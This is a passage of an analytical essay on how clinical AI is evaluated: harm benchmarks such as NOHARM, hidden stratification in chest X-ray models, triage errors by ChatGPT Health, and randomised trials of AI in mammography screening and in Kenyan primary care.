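In the 2026 version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues found that the best system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases, and the worst system's in 24.6%. In an earlier version, which covered 28 language models, the highest rate was 22.6%, so a NOHARM figure means little unless we know which version it comes from. As a control, the researchers scored a plan that only reassured the patient. It could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any of the systems had.

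More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions. A plan to do nothing can fail only by omission, so its 37% rate of severe errors means that about 37 cases in 100 included an action that all three raters considered essential. A system could make a severe omission only in those cases. The best system had a severe error rate of 2.9%, so it left out something essential in at most 8% of them. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out something essential in more than half of them.

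Doing nothing is an easy policy to beat on a test where most severe errors are omissions. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* instead sets its zero point at the score for flagging every patient as a possible heart attack. It deducts 7 points for completely missing a serious condition and 1 for escalating a harmless one, and gives serious and harmless cases equal weight. In a clinic where only 5% of patients had a serious condition, ranking systems this way would treat a missed case as 133 times as bad as a needless escalation. Case mix can therefore distort a harm score just as it distorts an error rate, even when the penalties are explicit.

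Systems that wrote longer answers left out less, so Wu and colleagues reduce the recall of any answer longer than 1,573 characters, or roughly 250 words. This is sensible, since a busy doctor may not read a list of 40 suggestions. But the reduction applies only to the F1 score, so a system could still lower its rate of severe errors by including every suggestion it can generate that isn't dangerous.

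Omissions also vary by subject. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm models do by leaving things out, on a scale from 0 to 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergency scenarios but 4 in one about harm reduction, which generally means advice for people who are going to take a risk anyway. The model's average score does not show which patients it is likely to fail.

Scores on NOHARM fell when physicians changed the wording or minor details of a case, and weaker models lost proportionally more. Part of this drop comes from the measurement method, because Wu and colleagues compared a system's normal score with its worst score across several variants. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the worst of ten scores would be below the average even if the changes made no difference. Doctors still have reason to care about the worst score, because they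 can't know whether their own wording is the one that produces it.

General ability was a poor guide to safety among the stronger models. Across all models, scores on general and medical benchmarks accounted for a median of 53% of the variation in severe error rates, but among the top half of models they accounted for only 9%. Some of this drop is inevitable, because correlations weaken when the models compared are more alike. Even so, a hospital choosing between two leading models would learn very little about their severe error rates from these scores.

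### What physicians did with the same cases

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised crossover trial with 101 fully qualified US physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six of the cases. For two, they could use web searches and medical references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time, and for the last two they could use anything they liked. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians can't explain differences in results between the conditions.

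The physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions with AI than in the one without. The gap was larger when the researchers compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI, but physicians chose whether to use it, so the difference could partly reflect who used it and on which cases. The improvement was small compared with the gap between unaided physicians and the leading models working alone, and the physicians who used AI scored lower than many of those models.

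One reason is that they didn't use the chatbot much. They sent it a message in 220 of the 404 responses where AI was allowed, and usually sent only one. Some preferred another tool. According to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026), which sells a medical AI system, physicians with a free choice used its product in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside chatbots in 19.8%.

The more important reason is that the physicians left out good advice. The researchers read the chat transcripts and found many appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4 that never appeared in the physician's plan. If the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model's own answers in those chats. The plans and the model's answers evidently each included good recommendations that the other lacked.

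This is better evidence about overruling AI than Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, because these physicians had the model's advice on their screens.

The physicians did not necessarily consider and reject each suggestion. They might have skimmed a long answer, or thought some steps too obvious to write down. Physicians made relatively more errors than the models in counselling, which includes telling patients when to come back, and relatively fewer in diagnosis. A doctor who always tells patients this in person may not bother to type it into a plan for a researcher. Some of the gap may reflect what doctors write rather than what they do, as with the doctors who wrote "continue home meds" in the MIRA study.

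The physicians also faced only cases that another doctor had found hard, as in Microsoft's puzzle set, so the test is weak evidence of how generalists compare with AI on their everyday patients. No specialists took the test, so it can't show whether AI gives better advice than the specialist's reply a doctor would normally receive.

Wu and colleagues respond, as Kohane did, by asking what AI should be compared with. Specialists are scarce in many places, and every system they tested had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing. That is a good argument for using AI where the alternative is doing nothing. But a doctor who is waiting for a specialist's reply usually does something in the meantime, so the trial's unaided physicians are a fairer comparison than the 37% for doing nothing. The leading models beat those physicians too, which is a stronger argument for using AI.

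### Whether a doctor's review makes the advice safe

Hospitals commonly rely on a doctor to check AI advice before it affects a patient. NOHARM suggests that this check is weakest against omissions, the most common severe error. A doctor can question a dangerous drug that the advice recommends, but will notice that an essential test is missing only if they already know it is needed, and doctors who ask a specialist for help often don't.

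Doctors can also accept bad advice. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a review of the field by the research network behind NOHARM. In several of the studies reviewed, clinicians followed incorrect AI recommendations even when they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have without AI.

Whether review helps depends on how often each of these things happens. Suppose that an AI system makes severe errors in 10 of 100 cases, 8 by omission and 2 by commission. A doctor who notices a quarter of the omissions and half of the dangerous recommendations will correct three of the ten. If the same doctor also drops an essential recommendation in 5 of the other 90 cases, patients end up with 12 severely flawed plans instead of 10. If the doctor drops only one, they end up with 8. (These figures are invented, because the trial did not test doctors as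 reviewers of finished plans.)

The trial therefore gives hospitals a reason to change what they ask the doctor to do, but it doesn't show that they should remove the doctor. For instance, software could list each recommendation separately and require the doctor to accept it or give a reason for rejecting it. This would prevent the doctor from omitting a recommendation by accident, but it wouldn't help with steps the AI system had left out.

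For those, Wu and colleagues tried using a second model as the reviewer. Teams of models did better than the best single model only when a strong model did the final review, and teams of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work. This makes sense if models from different companies tend to miss different things. A second model is much cheaper than a second specialist. But the researchers tested these teams only on the benchmark, so they don't know how doctors would respond to the revised advice.

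### From potential harm to harmed patients

No patient received any of the advice in this study. Wu and colleagues say their harm rates describe the selected cases and aren't estimates of how often such harm would happen in real care.

An omission in written advice harms a patient only if other things go wrong too. Suppose a system leaves out an essential cancer test for 29 patients in 1,000, which is the best system's severe error rate. If one in ten of those patients has the cancer, and doctors order the test anyway for half of them, one or two people would be harmed. With the worst system's 246 errors, about 12 people would be harmed under the same assumptions. The worst system would still be more than eight times as dangerous as the best, but only if its errors were as likely to reach patients and as likely to cause harm when they did. NOHARM's ratings measure the severity term in the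 expected-harm formula much better than the probability term.

The ratings also reflect the habits of the raters, most of whom were specialists at academic hospitals. They considered only medical harm to the patient, so an expensive and useless test counts little or not at all against a system unless it is also dangerous. A system that orders many tests will tend to look safer under these rules than it would to whoever pays for them.

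A language model from Google's Gemini family graded all the answers. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades at least as well as physicians' grades agreed with each other, but the researchers found it very strict about what counted as an error, so the absolute rates may be too high. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes replacing the physicians who rate harm with a jury of language models, because physicians' ratings are hard to obtain in large numbers. This would cost less, but a step that language models tend to omit could then be missing from both the advice and the answer key. NOHARM already carries a slight risk of this because language models generated its list of possible actions.

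OpenEvidence also points out in its press release that NOHARM has not been peer reviewed and advises taking it "with a grain of salt", before citing figures from the same study on its own popularity. The caution is fair, but peer review would not show whether a lower score in the study means fewer injured patients.

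## Chest X-rays and chatbot triage: errors concentrated in some patients

Weighing errors by severity still produces one average for all patients, and a system can have a good average while repeatedly failing the same kind of patient. Suppose that a system diagnoses 95% of 1,000 patients correctly, with the errors distributed like this:

| Patients | Correct | Misdiagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 900 typical patients | 97% | 27 |
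| 100 atypical patients | 77% | 23 |
| All 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

Almost half of the errors happen to a tenth of the patients. An atypical patient is nearly eight times as likely to be misdiagnosed as a typical one, but the overall accuracy would still be 95% if every patient had a 5% risk of misdiagnosis.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) made a well-known early claim that AI had overtaken doctors at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained a neural network on most of ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images labelled by software that extracted diseases from radiologists' reports. They then compared the network with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. The network's F1 score was 0.435. The radiologists averaged 0.387, but the best of them scored 0.442.

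These scores measure agreement more than accuracy. The comparison had no separate answer key, so the researchers scored CheXNet against the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. When readers disagree, a reader whose opinions fall in the middle will match the others better than they match each other, whether or not those opinions are right. Scores of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect, show that these radiologists disagreed a lot. They had only a frontal view and no patient history.

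Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained a version to detect all 14 conditions in the collection, including collapsed lung. They published an X-ray in which it correctly detected a collapsed lung, but the patient already had a chest drain, a tube doctors insert between the ribs to let out trapped air.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found that their classifier was far worse at detecting a collapsed lung when the X-ray didn't show a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. Most of the X-rays labelled as collapsed lung in their data did show one. Missing the collapse would do little harm to patients with a drain, because they have already been treated, but untreated patients need the diagnosis.

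This is a form of spectrum bias. A classifier tested mostly on patients with drains can score well and still miss many collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients don't yet have drains.

A network can come to rely on drains because training reinforces the use of anything that predicts the label. If most training images of collapsed lungs also show a drain, the network can label most of those images correctly just by detecting the drain.

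Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. The cases under one label include distinct subgroups, and the system does much worse on some of them. They also found the problem in bone X-rays, where they thought it unlikely to matter because the degenerative disease involved is rarely important or unexpected.

### Gaps between groups that hospitals record

Hospitals record age and sex, but not usually whether an X-ray shows a drain. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used such records to examine classifiers on three large collections of X-rays and a fourth that combined several sources. They found that the classifiers consistently underdiagnosed under-served patients, labelling them healthy when they were ill. They counted women, Black patients and people of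 low socioeconomic status among the under-served.

Finding that a model makes more errors in one group than another doesn't show why. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known difference in how well models detect collapsed lungs in men and women. Chest drains were more common in one sex than the other, and when the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Much of the apparent problem with women's X-rays came from the difference in drains, so adding more X-rays of women to the training data might not have fixed it.

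Models have changed a great deal since 2021, but researchers still find such gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested models that learn from images and text. On its largest dataset, the rate at which a model wrongly classified patients as free of disease differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, which suggests the model's cut-off for classifying someone as healthy is stricter for some groups than for others. Moving the cut-off for one group would reduce its missed cases but increase its false alarms.

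*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared demographic groups more carefully, by giving each group the same mixture of findings and labels. Otherwise, a model could look biased just because one group had more hard cases. It reports failures that were concentrated in particular findings and hidden by good overall accuracy. It also repeated its main test on images where a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung, because labels extracted from reports are less reliable.

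These gaps are a reason to prefer a radiologist only if radiologists have smaller ones. Collections like ChestX-ray14 can't be used to find out, because their labels come from radiologists' reports. If radiologists tend to miss disease in young women, the missed cases will be labeled healthy, and a model that also misses them will be scored as correct. In a fair comparison, other radiologists would read the same images, and their answers and the model's would be checked against something independent of the original report, such as a later CT scan. The comparison would also need many more patients than the 389 in CheXNet's test, who are too few to divide by age, sex and race.

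### ChatGPT Health at four levels of urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it could tell people how soon they needed care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 patient stories in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and the other with findings such as blood results added. They collected 960 answers by submitting each of the 60 versions in 16 variations, which changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion such as "it's nothing serious".

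Three of the authors, all physicians, decided how urgent each case was, using published guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted two adjacent levels of urgency, and ChatGPT Health almost always chose one of them. For the other half, only one level was correct:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 7.0% |
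| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 51.6% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35% and 48% for the least and most urgent cases, but those are the shares ChatGPT Health got right.)

The overall error rate is 34%, which isn't close to the rate at any of the four levels. If nearly all users had problems that could wait for weeks, the overall rate would approach 7%, but people with emergencies would be no safer.

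The direction of the errors also matters. When the chatbot misjudged a "monitor at home" case, it always advised an unnecessary visit to a doctor, but never to an emergency department. When it misjudged an emergency, it always advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital.

The 51.6% is an average over four emergency vignettes that covered only two conditions. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong advice in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack, but in only 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the researchers later tested it on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, all 128 answers were right. Including those answers would have lowered the error rate for emergencies to 17%.

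A referee wrote in the study's *Peer Review File* (2026) that the model seemed to do better on emergencies than the paper first implied. The same referee objected to treating the 960 answers as separate tests, because most of the variations hardly changed the advice. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed, and acknowledged that they had not tested other acute illnesses.

One of the study's most worrying results would have been hard to find by comparing the usual groups. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. For one man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette contained only his symptoms. When the vignette also included normal blood results, which don't make someone less suicidal, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

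### How the answer format changed the result

Ramaswamy and colleagues' prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. A referee said that real patients don't write like that, and suggested letting the model answer freely. The researchers replied that they needed a uniform format to isolate the effects of things like race and a friend's reassurance, and listed the forced choice as a limitation.

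Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available to them in Australia, so they gave one variation of each of the 60 vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The share of emergencies that the models rated as less urgent varied widely:

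| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The 50% figure understates how good the free-text answers were. The advice was typically to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department at once if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The models that graded these answers had to use the original four levels and classified them as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as an error.

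An earlier version of the critics' paper argued that natural conversation improves the models' triage. In this more careful test, the models were slightly less accurate across all 60 vignettes with natural wording and free-text answers (78.7%) than with the original prompt (81.8%), and the critics withdrew the general claim.

Their more damaging criticism concerns the answer key. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health under-triaged. But one critic, a physician with emergency experience, disputed that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department. If that view is reasonable, 28 of the 33 emergency errors are in doubt. In the other five, ChatGPT Health told people whose blood tests showed ketoacidosis that they could wait, which is much harder to defend.

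The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but the critics' results support the finding that the errors are concentrated. With the original prompt, the six models made eight emergency errors, all on the vignette of the asthma attack described without measurements. The critics never tested ChatGPT Health, so they can't show that it would have done better in another format.

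According to DHInsights, OpenAI made a similar objection, saying that people are supposed to use the tool in a conversation and add details as it asks for them. The researchers answered that a tool which fails with clear, complete information is unlikely to do better when patients leave things out. This assumes that a chatbot can't recover the missing facts by asking questions, which the prompt stopped it from doing. But patients may also answer its questions badly, so OpenAI's objection doesn't show that conversation would fix the problem. Neither study let the patient reply, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test with scripted replies.

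Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that people will use such tools in this way whether or not they are meant to. That is a good reason to test emergencies, even if they are a small share of the questions. The result may not apply to the current product, because OpenAI has since announced a new version (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

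### Doctors' errors are uneven too

Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't test any clinicians on their vignettes. Kohane said after the study that language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes" (TechTarget, *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, 2026). But he also argues that AI should be compared with the care patients actually get, and by that standard we would also need to know how nurses, telephone advice lines or the patients themselves would have judged the same cases.

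Ranji (2026), in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, says that human clinicians are currently better than AI at real-world triage. But in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses assigned the correct level of urgency to only 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3, both older models. The study used physicians' assessments as the correct answers, so it could not count the physicians' own mistakes.

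Doctors' errors are also concentrated in some patients. In the Medicare study of people sent home from emergency departments, potential missed diagnoses were about seven times as common for spinal abscess as for bleeding in the brain. Defenders of AI can fairly reply that uneven errors are no argument against a system if the doctors it would replace also make uneven errors.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on which patients the doctors' errors affect. The table compares the system from the start of this section with two imaginary groups of doctors who have the same overall accuracy.

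| | Typical patients (90%) | Atypical patients (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 97% | 77% | 95% |
| Doctors with uneven errors | 95% | 75% | 93% |
| Doctors with even errors | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Atypical patients are better off with the doctors than with the system if the doctors' errors are spread evenly across patients. If the errors are uneven, these patients are better off with the system, even though it serves them badly. We can't tell which is the case from the system's 20-point gap or the doctors' overall 93%.

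Sometimes comparing error rates within groups of patients doesn't change which system does best. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In high-risk cases, where mistakes matter most, the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, but ChatGPT-5.5 still had the lowest rate.

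Error rates by group help patients only if they can tell which group they belong to. People who ask a chatbot how urgent their problem is don't know whether it's an emergency, so they can't tell whether a high error rate for emergencies applies to them. But people usually know whether they have asthma, so a high error rate for asthma attacks could warn them.

### Small groups and false alarms

The main cost of comparing group by group is that each comparison rests on fewer patients. If a system is right for a share $p$ of $n$ patients, the 95% confidence interval extends by roughly this much on either side:

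$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the system in the opening table, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for all 1,000 patients but 8 points for the 100 atypical ones, so its true accuracy for atypical patients could be anywhere from about 69% to 85%. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 atypical patients, or about 17,000 patients in total if the researchers recruited at random. They could save money by deliberately recruiting more atypical patients, but they shouldn't report that sample's average as the system's overall accuracy.

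Ramaswamy and colleagues had this problem when they checked for racial bias. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The true difference could have been anything from about 8 points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them, so the study was compatible with both no bias and serious bias. Ramaswamy and colleagues say they can't draw a definite conclusion, and it would have been wrong to report that the tool was unbiased.

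Small groups can also produce large differences by chance. In the ketoacidosis vignette with blood results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in four of eight answers when he was Black and one of eight when he was white. If race made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would still occur about 28% of the time.

The more groups researchers examine, the more such differences they will find. Dividing patients by two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups gives 40 combinations. If a system is equally accurate for all of them and researchers test each one at the usual 5% level, they should expect about two false alarms. The chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, if the tests are independent.

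Statisticians can control this by demanding stronger evidence when they run more tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues named eight tests in advance and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the smallest of the eight p-values has to be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on until one fails. Only the effect of a friend's or relative's opinion passed. The correction makes false alarms less likely but misses more real differences, which is a bad trade for a small group that the system does fail.

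A better approach is to test a few groups that there is reason to worry about, then check any surprising result on new patients. A result is much more credible if it has a plausible mechanism. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' finding is convincing partly because it's easy to see how a network could learn to detect drains, whereas a high error rate among left-handed patients in their forties would probably be a coincidence.

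Researchers can't compare error rates between groups that nobody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some errors depend on subtle differences in how a machine took the image, which don't appear in a patient's notes. Software can look for clusters of similar images on which a model often fails, but it generally relies on the model's internal description of each image. That description may lack the details that explain the errors, because training encourages the model to discard details that seem irrelevant to the diagnosis. A radiologist reviewing the missed cases may do better when the cause is visible, like the absence of a chest drain.

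## Mammography and Kenyan clinics: comparing error rates in routine care

Researchers can't correct for differences between patients that nobody recorded, but random assignment tends to balance them. If a computer decides by chance who receives AI-supported care and who receives usual care, both groups come from the same population, so they should have roughly the same case mix, including unrecorded features.

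A trial can also work without a set of correct answers prepared in advance, because researchers follow both groups and record what happens to them, such as who turns out to have cancer.

Random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other, but small groups can still differ by chance, and neither group necessarily resembles patients elsewhere.

### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) in the Swedish screening programme, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether an AI system could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

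In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe a trial in which software randomly assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken her images, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists looked at after first reading the scan without the marks. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

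Transpara sorted the scans well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 7% had a score of 10, and they had 85% of the cancers that screening found, or about one cancer for every 14 scans. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 scans.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results from the full trial of nearly 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two radiologists, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The radiologists with AI recalled 2.1% of women, compared with 1.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, and did 44% fewer readings.

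### Showing that a method is not much worse

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial used this measure because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the AI group missed fewer. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and counting them doesn't depend on what the radiologists thought of the scan.

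MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, so the whole confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to lie below 1.2. Finding no significant difference wasn't enough, because a trial that is too small can find none even when one method is much worse.

The researchers chose a margin of 20% by weighing extra interval cancers against the radiologists' time, which is a judgement about values as much as statistics. When two radiologists read every scan, there are about 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women. The margin allows up to 35 more in exchange for nearly halving the reading. Someone who considers 35 too many could reasonably demand a margin of 10%, but a trial would need almost four times as many women to test it.

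Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test.

The trial was harder to pass than its 20% margin suggests. There were so few interval cancers that if both groups had had the same rate, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34, beyond the margin, and the trial would have failed. It passed because the AI group had fewer interval cancers. But the actual confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces them.

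### More cancers found, but the same error rate

The table shows the errors in each group, calculated from the published results. False alarms are women without cancer whom radiologists recalled.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers plus false alarms | 854 | 858 |
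| Overall error rate | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Reporting only the overall error rate would suggest that AI made no difference, even though radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers.

This happens because only about 7 women in 1,000 had a cancer that either screening or a later diagnosis revealed. As a result, about nine in ten errors were false alarms. A fall of one percentage point in the usual group's specificity would have added about 525 false alarms, more than the total number of cancers. Sending every woman home without looking at her scan would have produced 355 errors, fewer than half as many as the radiologists made.

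The overall error rate also counts a false alarm and a missed cancer equally. Not every interval cancer is the reader's mistake. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier scan. The rest were harder to see or may have grown since.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. A pathologist examining the tissue will correctly call it cancer, so the detection counts as a success in the trial. But the woman may have surgery and radiotherapy that she didn't need. A method that finds more of these harmless cancers will therefore look more accurate.

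We can't rule this out from MASAI's figures. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, but doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, including interval cancers. A difference of 65 or more in either direction would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the 76 extra cancers found at screening would all have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had 11 fewer.

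Most of the extra cancers would therefore either have appeared later or never have appeared. Detecting the first kind would benefit patients if earlier treatment helps, and detecting the second would harm them.

The same doubt applies to the rise in sensitivity, which here means the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% could therefore have occurred without any benefit to patients.

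There is decent evidence that many of the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group, including 21 more that were not luminal A, the least aggressive common type. The AI group also had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and carry the greatest risk of overdiagnosis. But 12 of these were high-grade, and the lowest-grade cases, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase.

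*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) concludes that the extra cancers suggest real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is weaker evidence than the paper implies, because small cancers that haven't spread include both those caught early and those that were never going to spread. The increase in aggressive types is stronger evidence of benefit.

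An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* notes that the interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Both differences favour AI, but neither is large enough to rule out chance.

Later screenings could largely show whether AI is finding cancers early or overdiagnosing them. If AI found cancers early, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time, and the totals in the two groups should converge. If the gap lasts for many years while both groups get the same screening, overdiagnosis is the likely reason. MASAI has not reported whether fewer women died in the AI group.

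### A larger study without random assignment

The German study PRAIM, published in January 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was more than four times as large as MASAI. It reported that radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI, without more recalls. But the radiologists chose whether to use the AI system on each scan.

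That choice matters because cancers are so rare. If radiologists had used AI for 54% of the scans that showed a cancer and 50% of the others, the AI group's detection rate would have been about 17% higher than the other group's, even with an AI system that did nothing. PRAIM's researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, but they could adjust only for differences that had been measured.

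On its own, PRAIM would be much weaker evidence than its size suggests, but MASAI makes PRAIM's result more believable. The 18% increase is well within MASAI's confidence interval, and PRAIM suggests that the benefit isn't limited to one Swedish hospital's radiologists and one company's software.

### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Mammography is a narrow task, and pathologists and cancer registries eventually supply most of the correct answers. General practice is broader, and its diagnoses are harder to check. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, treat everything from coughs to chest pain. Researchers from Penda and OpenAI tested an assistant called AI Consult in nearly 40,000 visits (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). OpenAI paid for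 the study.

AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's electronic notes. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran whenever the clinician finished filling in an important field, such as the diagnosis or medication. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician could choose to read, and red for a serious one that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

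Penda randomly divided the clinicians within each of 15 clinics, giving 57 the assistant and 49 the ordinary software. Because it randomised clinicians rather than individual patients, the comparison depended partly on which clinicians happened to be in each group. A further analysis that allowed for this gave similar results for diagnosis and treatment.

To count errors, 108 physicians read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

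Those are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 34% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The assistant prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, but raters still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits by clinicians who used it.

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Judging by the published agreement score, they agreed on whether there was a treatment error about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had reported errors at the same rates but at random. Since the raters didn't know who had used AI, their disagreement probably made the difference between the groups look smaller.

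A more serious concern is that the physicians rated notes and never saw patients. Clinicians with AI wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study. If a clinician asked about allergies but didn't write it down, the visit would look worse than it was, and a reminder to write it down would look like better care. Fuller notes can't easily explain all of the difference between the groups, because the raters also found fewer inappropriate drugs in the AI group.

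The benefit also depended on persuading clinicians to use the advice. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help them, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The 13% reduction came from the following seven weeks. The median visit took about three minutes longer with AI.

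Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about four in ten patients answered.

These percentages are far smaller than the error rates. The raters found something seriously wrong with the treatment in about half of all visits, but about 96% of the patients who answered felt better a week later. Many probably had illnesses that would have passed anyway. Some errors, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or a missed case of high blood pressure, also cause harm too slowly to show up in a phone call eight days later.

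### The later trial: better notes, same outcomes

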